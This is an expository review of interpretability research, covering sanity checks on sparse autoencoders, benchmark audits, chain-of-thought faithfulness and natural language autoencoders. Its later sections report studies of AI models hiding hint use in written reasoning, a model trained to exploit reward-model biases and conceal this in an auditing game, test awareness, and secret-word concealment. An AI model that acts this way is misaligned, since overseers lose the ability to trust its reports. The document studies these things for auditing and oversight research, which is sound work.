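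Unlike probes, SAEs also need no labels, so they might reveal concepts that no one had thought to look for, which appealed to people worried about models that hide their aims. Other groups soon trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on Google's Gemma 2, so size did not seem to be an obstacle. Google DeepMind published its Gemma SAEs for free as Gemma Scope, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone type in a sentence and see which labelled latents it activated. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out that the latents active on an arbitrary sentence often do not match any clear explanation. Researchers had found the well-known examples by starting with a latent and looking at the texts that activated it most.

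### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on several open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

| Version | Weights | Numbers that represent each word |
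|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Fully re-randomized | random, with the mean and spread of the learned ones | random, with the mean and spread of the learned ones |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | random, as above | learned |
| Step 0 | as they were before training began | as they were before training began |
| Control | learned | new random numbers every time the word appears |

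In the control, the word "file" has different numbers each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

For each SAE, the researchers picked 100 latents at random and had a language model write a label for each. They then gave a model the label and texts with some words marked, and asked it in which texts the marked words had activated the latent. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked text gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

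In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped from layer to layer, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions did noticeably worse than the trained one. Variance explained was broadly similar for the trained and random versions, and often far lower for the control.

A random network can produce readable latents because multiplying by random weights does not destroy superposition. If W is a table of random weights,

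W x = Σ_j a_j (W f_j)

The directions have changed, but the amounts a_j have not, so they are still mostly zero. Text is already sparse in this way because any given word is absent from most positions. An SAE can therefore recover words from a layer that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy data that random layers with max(0, …) units make activations sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

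Other researchers replied that the labelling method explains much of the result. Latents that activate on only one word, such as "file", are the easiest to label, and their labels are the easiest to check. A dictionary full of such latents can score very well without containing anything abstract. Anthropic had tried SAEs on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Many of the latents activated on single words, while others activated on bits of code or mathematical markup that seemed arbitrary to the researchers. The labelling scores did distinguish the trained version of this small model from the random one.

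Heap and colleagues' own data support the reply. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words, using entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that activates on one word and 3 bits for one that activates equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. SAEs on trained networks therefore do find something produced by training. The reply explains the result, but it also means that the labelling score misses this effect of training, which matters for anyone who had relied on the score.

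Averaging scores over latents hides a related problem. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which most latents each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do all of the reconstruction. A random sample would consist almost entirely of word-pair latents, so the average score would be excellent. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it activates.

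Results from text may not carry over to other data. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, is not contained in a single input symbol the way a word is.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They then randomized parts of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized the network.

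The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They gave the SAEs the right settings from the start, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. They then used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) to check whether any latent pointed in nearly the same direction as each true feature.

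| Design | Equally common features: variance explained | Equally common features: recovered | Mostly rare features: variance explained | Mostly rare features: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none | 0.71 | 7% to 9% |
| TopK | not stated | 99.9% | 0.71 | 43% |

Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real models, the SAEs recovered almost only the common ones. The feature probabilities in this set-up were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 316,000, so the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss that whole half with almost no loss in variance explained. This is worrying for safety researchers because a concept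 connected with rare bad behaviour may well be in the half that is missed.

Rarity can't explain the first two columns of results, where all features were equally common. TopK found nearly all of them, so the data contained enough information, but the other three designs reached a different dictionary that explained two thirds of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for such alternatives. The experiment used toy data in which features occur independently of one another, and the share recovered would differ on other data. On a synthetic benchmark with more realistic structure, TopK again came closest to the true features. The other designs were much further from them, despite explaining between 77% and 89% of the variance.

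No one knows the true features of real activations, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, the latents' directions (the decoder) were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder weights, which set what each latent responds to, were random and fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, each latent's direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

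The soft-frozen SAEs scored about as well on labels as the complete ones, 0.87 against 0.90. For this score, one language model labeled each latent from up to 15 texts that strongly activated it, and another used the label to sort 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues had shown that tests with a similar even split often fail to detect labels that are too broad. The table gives three other scores for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "One-latent probe" is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most relevant latent, and "editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

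| SAE | Variance explained | One-latent probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single handicapped SAE matched the complete one on everything. The paper's main claim, that the baselines match complete SAEs, relies on scores from two different baselines. The SAE with random directions scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the complete SAE, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the complete SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though their lead was often smaller than one would expect over a dictionary of random directions.

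The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a particular feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range. This is true of an exact match, but training could still turn each latent a long way towards a useful feature. They also tested tighter limits, and at a similarity of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. These scores are still close to the complete SAE's, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

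The gaps are small partly because there are 73,728 latents to choose from, and some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Some tests also hardly distinguish between the complete and handicapped versions. On a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for editing.

### How both papers narrowed their claims

Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. By the time it appeared at ICLR in 2026, they had changed the title to one about automated metrics that do not distinguish trained from random transformers. In the final text, they write that SAEs may capture something in trained transformers that is missing from random ones, and that only the average scores fail to show it.

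The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task". It concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The ICML abstract attributed the failure to three of four designs and concluded that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Both abstracts give the same scores on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues added that their findings are a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

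The experiments support only the narrower conclusions. If a complete SAE and a handicapped one get the same score, either the complete one has learned nothing extra or the score cannot detect what it has learned, and Heap's entropy results point to the second. The broader claim has nevertheless persisted since the revision. In a list of SAEs' documented limitations, the later version of Korznikov and colleagues' paper still cites Heap and colleagues under the old title as evidence that SAEs find "spurious features".

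### Tests against simpler tools

A more direct way to judge SAEs is to test them on a task that people already do with other methods. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported such a test, in which the task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. The test set included harmless requests that looked harmful, and harmful requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training.

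An ordinary linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than one that used every activation.

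Smith and colleagues retrained the SAEs partly on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. Its AUROC on unfamiliar requests was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of the probe trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. They could not tell whether the SAE had missed a concept that the model has or the model has no single concept of harmful intent, though the distinction matters little for detecting harmful requests.

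The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They thought their own result was not enough to justify this, but other groups' similar findings on other tasks and the difficulty of finding convincing successes persuaded them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAEs would help a probe. They collected 113 classification tasks and made them difficult in four ways: very few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data of a different kind from the training data. For each task, they used held-out data to choose the best of several standard methods, then chose again with SAE probes added to the candidates. This showed how much someone who already had the standard methods would gain from SAEs. SAEs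 gave no consistent advantage in any of the four conditions.

Kantamneni and Engels described in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how promising results had repeatedly vanished when they improved the comparison. SAE probes that used only the last position in a text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could take the highest activation from anywhere in the text, but the standard methods were still using only the last position. When those methods could also use the whole text, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

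A reader objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, but the model may represent some concepts more clearly at other layers. Some tasks may also depend on hundreds of features, but an SAE probe could use at most 128. The objection is sound if the test is meant to show whether SAEs find real features, but the reader accepted that it doesn't help anyone who planned to use SAEs as probes.

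### The dispute about steering

Golden Gate Claude had suggested that SAEs were good for steering, meaning changing activations to make a model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), from a group that included Wu and Geiger of the dispute over DAS, turned this into a benchmark. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean

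3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the question therefore gets nothing, and one with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best. SAEs also did worse than difference in means, a simple method that adds to the model's activations the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Defenders of SAEs can fairly say that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This does not explain why SAEs did worse than difference in means, although that method needs labelled examples.

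The replies argued that *AxBench* had used the wrong latents. It relied on existing labels, which describe what activates a latent, but steering depends on what the latent does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most latents do well on one of these but few do well on both. After it discarded latents with little effect on the output, SAEs were the best internal method at one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another.

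Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches that also had a measurable effect on the output. They chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. These latents came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that *AxBench* had used as a reference, but did not match prompting.

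The claim in their subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" goes a little further than that result. The method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need was what made SAEs attractive. Because the method keeps only the best matches, the experiment shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good latent for any concept a user wants. It does show that bad labels caused a good part of the poor result in *AxBench*.

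Choosing latents remains difficult. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to select latents based on both what activates them and how they change the output, and tested this on 500 *AxBench* concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 23.2% higher than with no selection and 30.5% higher than with the filter from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, so the older filter did slightly worse than no selection in this test. The average without selection was 0.140 out of a possible 2, so the score was still very low after the improvement.

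### Checking the benchmark

Most researchers trying to build better SAEs compared them using SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes labelling, probing and editing. Chanin, who had helped to develop it, audited six of the tests in 2026. He first ran them five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be unlikely to be due to chance.

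| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 tasks, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a bias, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted damage, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last two tests, researchers delete latents. In one, they train a probe on biased data, such as data with only male doctors, delete the latents associated with gender, and measure how much of the bias goes away. In the other, they delete the latents that matter most for recognizing one profession and check that the probes for other professions still work. On this second test, an SAE would have to score nearly twice the average for a single run to show that it was better. The labelling test is much less noisy, which suggests that the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' study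 was small but real.

Chanin then saved copies of four SAEs throughout their training. When the two deletion tests removed 500 latents, the SAEs' scores fell as training went on. He also built a perfect SAE by hand for artificial data with known features, and at the usual setting it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the bias test. With 500 latents deleted, SAEs that were closer to the true features tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. He recommended that people stop using both tests.

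Probing did much better. For concepts the dictionary could cover at least in part, probing scores rose with the true quality of the SAE, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87. The most consistent version uses the 113 tasks Kantamneni and colleagues had collected to compare SAEs with ordinary probes. But scores near the top of the range don't distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. On the easiest artificial tasks, with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

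Small improvements are the hardest to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to the features recovered. On nine other scores, a different variant did best in each of the three training runs. A slight improvement on one of these scores in a single run may therefore be luck. Findings of no progress are uncertain for the same reason, including Kantamneni and Engels's conclusion that newer designs were hardly better than old ones. The audit compared SAEs with one another using only one language model and artificial data, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere.

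### Finding flaws in data

SAEs have been most useful for suggesting things to check. Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful request was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data, which probably also helped the ordinary probes that later beat the SAEs.

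Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent led them to sentences with the wrong label. In a collection of texts by people and by AI, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space. They later found the same flaws without an SAE, by checking which words in a large body of text scored highest on an ordinary probe. But the SAE was much easier to use because its latents already had labels. They also suspected that the ordinary probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

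The criticisms do not undermine this use, because it does not require the latents to be the network's true features. A label only has to suggest where to look, and anyone can then count the question marks. The SAE can come from a different model than the one someone plans to train, since the flaw is in the data. Smith and colleagues also thought SAEs were promising for generating hypotheses about collections of labelled text, auditing models, and investigating strange behaviour when no one yet knows what to probe for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later argued more generally for judging methods by tasks of this kind. Anthropic went on to develop natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences instead of latents.

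## Explanations in words, 2022 to 2026: written reasoning and translated activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce prose, so researchers do not have to label latents. Since 2022, language models had already been writing out their reasoning before they answered, and many people read this text as a record of the model's thinking. Both kinds of explanation are easy to follow, but their wording does not show whether they are faithful.

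### Reasoning written before the answer

In 2022, researchers found that language models solve many more arithmetic and logic problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and it computes each one from all the text so far, including what it has already written. If it has written that 3 boxes of 12 make 36, it can use the 36 in the next step. Because the model uses this text in its calculation, written reasoning was a better candidate for a faithful explanation than a heatmap. But the model can also carry information from the prompt to the answer in its activations, without writing it down.

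In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose right answer was always option (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that the models gave for their wrong answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

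Developers later trained "reasoning models" to think at length before answering, so their written reasoning might have become more complete. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

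These experiments show that written reasoning leaves things out, but not that the steps it includes are false. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that written reasoning can still be highly informative. A model can copy a hinted answer without mentioning it, but when METR used clues too complicated for the model to use without working through them in writing, that work almost always appeared in the text. If METR is right, the lack of any mention in a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model did not use a hint, but better evidence that it did not carry out a long and difficult plan.

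*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the opposite problem, text that is no longer needed to reach the answer. It used probes to read the final answer from a model's activations while the model was still reasoning. The model sometimes kept writing long after the probe could predict its answer, and how often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model early cut up to 68% of the text with very little loss of accuracy, so much of the remaining reasoning was unnecessary. The probe results alone would have shown only that the answer was readable from the activations.

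*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that models' explanations of themselves are faithful, but it also criticizes the tests of faithfulness. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence for or against an explanation.

### Describing one activation

An NLA doesn't rely on what the model chooses to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the network, along with a request to describe it, and writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training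 rewards the verbalizer with

reward = −‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. An SAE has to rebuild an activation from a few active latents, while an NLA has to rebuild it from a few hundred words.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first gave Claude Opus 4.5 hundreds of thousands of text snippets and asked it to guess what a model reading each one would be thinking about. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This warm start gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned in the warm start.

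### A code that works without being true

Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it reads about dogs and (0, 1) when it reads about baking. A verbalizer could describe these activations correctly or swap the two descriptions.

| Text | Activation | Truthful description | Swapped description |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | (1, 0) | "dogs" | "baking" |
| About baking | (0, 1) | "baking" | "dogs" |

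A reconstructor trained on the swapped descriptions learns to turn "baking" into (1, 0), so it makes no errors and the verbalizer gets the full reward. The reward depends on whether descriptions distinguish activations, and false descriptions can do that as well as true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that their objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

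Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had concluded that the model derives "Texas" before answering, and when they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That experiment could have shown the explanation to be wrong. An NLA's reconstructor cannot test an explanation this way, because it is trained to decode whatever the verbalizer writes.

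### Anthropic's own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the model's input text. One NLA description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another named a particular Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, did not mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to single statements.

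They also tested whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This rules out codes hidden in punctuation or word order, but not the swapped code in the table, which would survive translation into French.

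To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers edited them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme in this model.

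The result shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a change that makes the model write about mice. That might have worked even if the model had not been planning to write "rabbit". A second experiment partly addresses this objection. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction, even though the edit did not name the desired output. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions or a leaning towards one output rather than a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

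The descriptions led to at least one discovery that anyone could check without trusting the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA kept describing the user as a Russian speaker, even before the message gave any plausible clue. This suggested that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and the researchers found such examples in the data. Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents in the same way to find a flaw involving question marks.

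Claims about what a model suspects are harder to check. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations, produced descriptions suggesting that Claude knew it was being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, such descriptions tended to become rarer. They also became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and less common when they steered it away. These sensible checks show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same results even if the model believed nothing about being tested.

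### The auditing game

Anthropic's most practical test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

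Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won only 12% to 15% of the time, but auditors with other tools, including SAEs, won less than 3% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the scoring rules of an earlier version of the game to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, the kind an NLA supplies. An NLA also raised the win rate of auditors who could search all of the training data. When they could search only the part that contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

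### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start is the main reason to expect true descriptions, so in the summer of 2026 researchers tested what happens when its statements are false. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. For one NLA's warm start, they asked Claude for its best guesses, as Anthropic had. For another's, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. A language model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text. The researchers called such claims "plausible".

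| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 21% | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.08% | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements caught up almost completely on reconstruction, but over 99% of its claims were still implausible. Training reduced the other NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. A user could not tell from the final variance explained, 0.68 or 0.70, which NLA was about ten times as likely to make a true claim.

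One reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word still reached a variance explained of 0.67. The last word therefore seems to account for most of the score, but users mainly want the rest of the description. The false claims may also have been related to the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn, as in the swapped code.

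Training removed some false material. When Claude's guesses all ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped it within 100 training steps. A sentence that appears in every description takes up space without helping to reconstruct an activation, but a wrong name can help if the verbalizer uses different wrong names for different activations.

The test used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own set-up for that model, so the percentages probably don't apply to larger models. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims much more often, but it explained less of the variance (0.61) than either Qwen NLA. This comparison therefore also gives no reason to treat variance explained as a measure of truth.

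In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's method on three open models and found a similar pattern. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults, whereas Anthropic had reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In descriptions from the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text.

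The descriptions were still useful. A separate language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how a description can be informative and still contain false claims. The text gave the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart, and the description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming, but then gave three wrong names. The rate of unsupported claims also overstates the errors somewhat, because it counts even correct claims about the model's thoughts if they go beyond the text.

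### Whose knowledge a description reports

A verbalizer is a language model, so its output may come from its own knowledge rather than the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), which examined older methods that ask a second model questions about the first model's activations. On a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, the better of two methods averaged 64% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text, so a good score on this test is not evidence that a method reads anything from the activations.

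Li and colleagues then trained the target model on facts about invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The target learned these facts, but the describing models, which had not been trained on them, got every question about them wrong. When the people had realistic names and shuffled facts, the describing models tended to give the answer the name suggested instead of the one the target had learned.

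They also reversed the arrangement, so that only the describing model had information about the invented people. The describing model should then have scored zero, because the target had no information about them, but it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would be right at least a tenth of the time. One of the methods also had many attempts at each question.

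*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes another way to answer questions about a model without reading its deeper state. Activation oracles are models trained to answer any question about an activation. Much of their training is predicting nearby words, so they can reconstruct the text around the activation and answer from that. On three tasks where this could not help, they did little or no better than chance. For arithmetic problems, an oracle kept giving the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

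NLAs do somewhat better on a test that blocks both shortcuts. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had each been trained to conceal a secret word, and described their activations with a verbalizer trained on the original model, before any secret was added. At positions where the text was the same for all the models, the verbalizer named the correct secret word 12% to 25% of the time. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's training could have revealed which word each model was concealing, so that information must have come from the activations.

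Such hits still need to be compared with how often the word appears when it isn't the hidden word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method seemed to do especially well on models whose hidden word was "book" or "song". But a control showed that, for one model family, "book" also appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models hiding a different word. Most other words rarely appeared by accident.

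Li and colleagues' concern also applies to the auditing game. Anthropic had made the verbalizer from the deceptive model, so it contained the same information about the invented Oxford study and might have mentioned the study without finding it in the activation. But verbalizers made for a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models, although they started with the same information, so the activations must have made a difference. Where the verbalizer got its answer hardly matters to an auditor, because any information in a copy of the model is also a clue about the model.

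### Predicting what a model would do

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of such changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts because the parameters were named "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The researchers ran each prompt many times, so their results don't depend on single runs.

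They then gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or SAE latents. Predictors with these tools did no better than those that only read the conversation, for either of two target models and with predictors from three companies. The team, which included three of the researchers who had developed NLAs, tried hard to get better results, and even ran an AI model overnight to optimize how the tools were used.

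The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In a smaller study, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood similarly found that NLA descriptions could mention an influence on the model without indicating whether it had changed the outcome. Perhaps a single activation doesn't contain information about what the model would have done otherwise. NLAs could still be useful for auditing models with a hidden aim, because the auditor needs to discover a theme, and a description can supply one without making a causal claim.

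Asking the model itself about its behaviour may be more promising. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved on new cases, including ones with planted hints like those in the chain-of-thought experiments. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

### Changing the reward

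Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the reward treats partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a useful description. Their method, Flow-NLA, instead gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description. If the noisy version could have come from an activation pointing either right or up, "horizontal" establishes that the activation points right.

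On Gemma-3-12B, the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78% with the usual reward to 61% with Flow-NLA, and the descriptions remained about as useful for predictions. The fall was smaller on the other two models, at about 12 and 8.5 percentage points. Most claims were still unsupported, and Flow-NLA, like the usual reward, doesn't check whether claims are true.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training that directly rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Claude judged the claims by comparing each description with the text and with likely continuations. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. An earlier attempt to apply the reward throughout training had mostly taught the verbalizer to be vague. Claude could not check claims about the model's inner state,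 so these were neither rewarded nor penalized, although people most want these claims from an NLA.

To test claims of that kind, Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model picks up from a text but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, it did better with an NLA's descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information the model does not readily put into words. But some of the benefit may come from the warm start, because the verbalizer learned to write from descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model.

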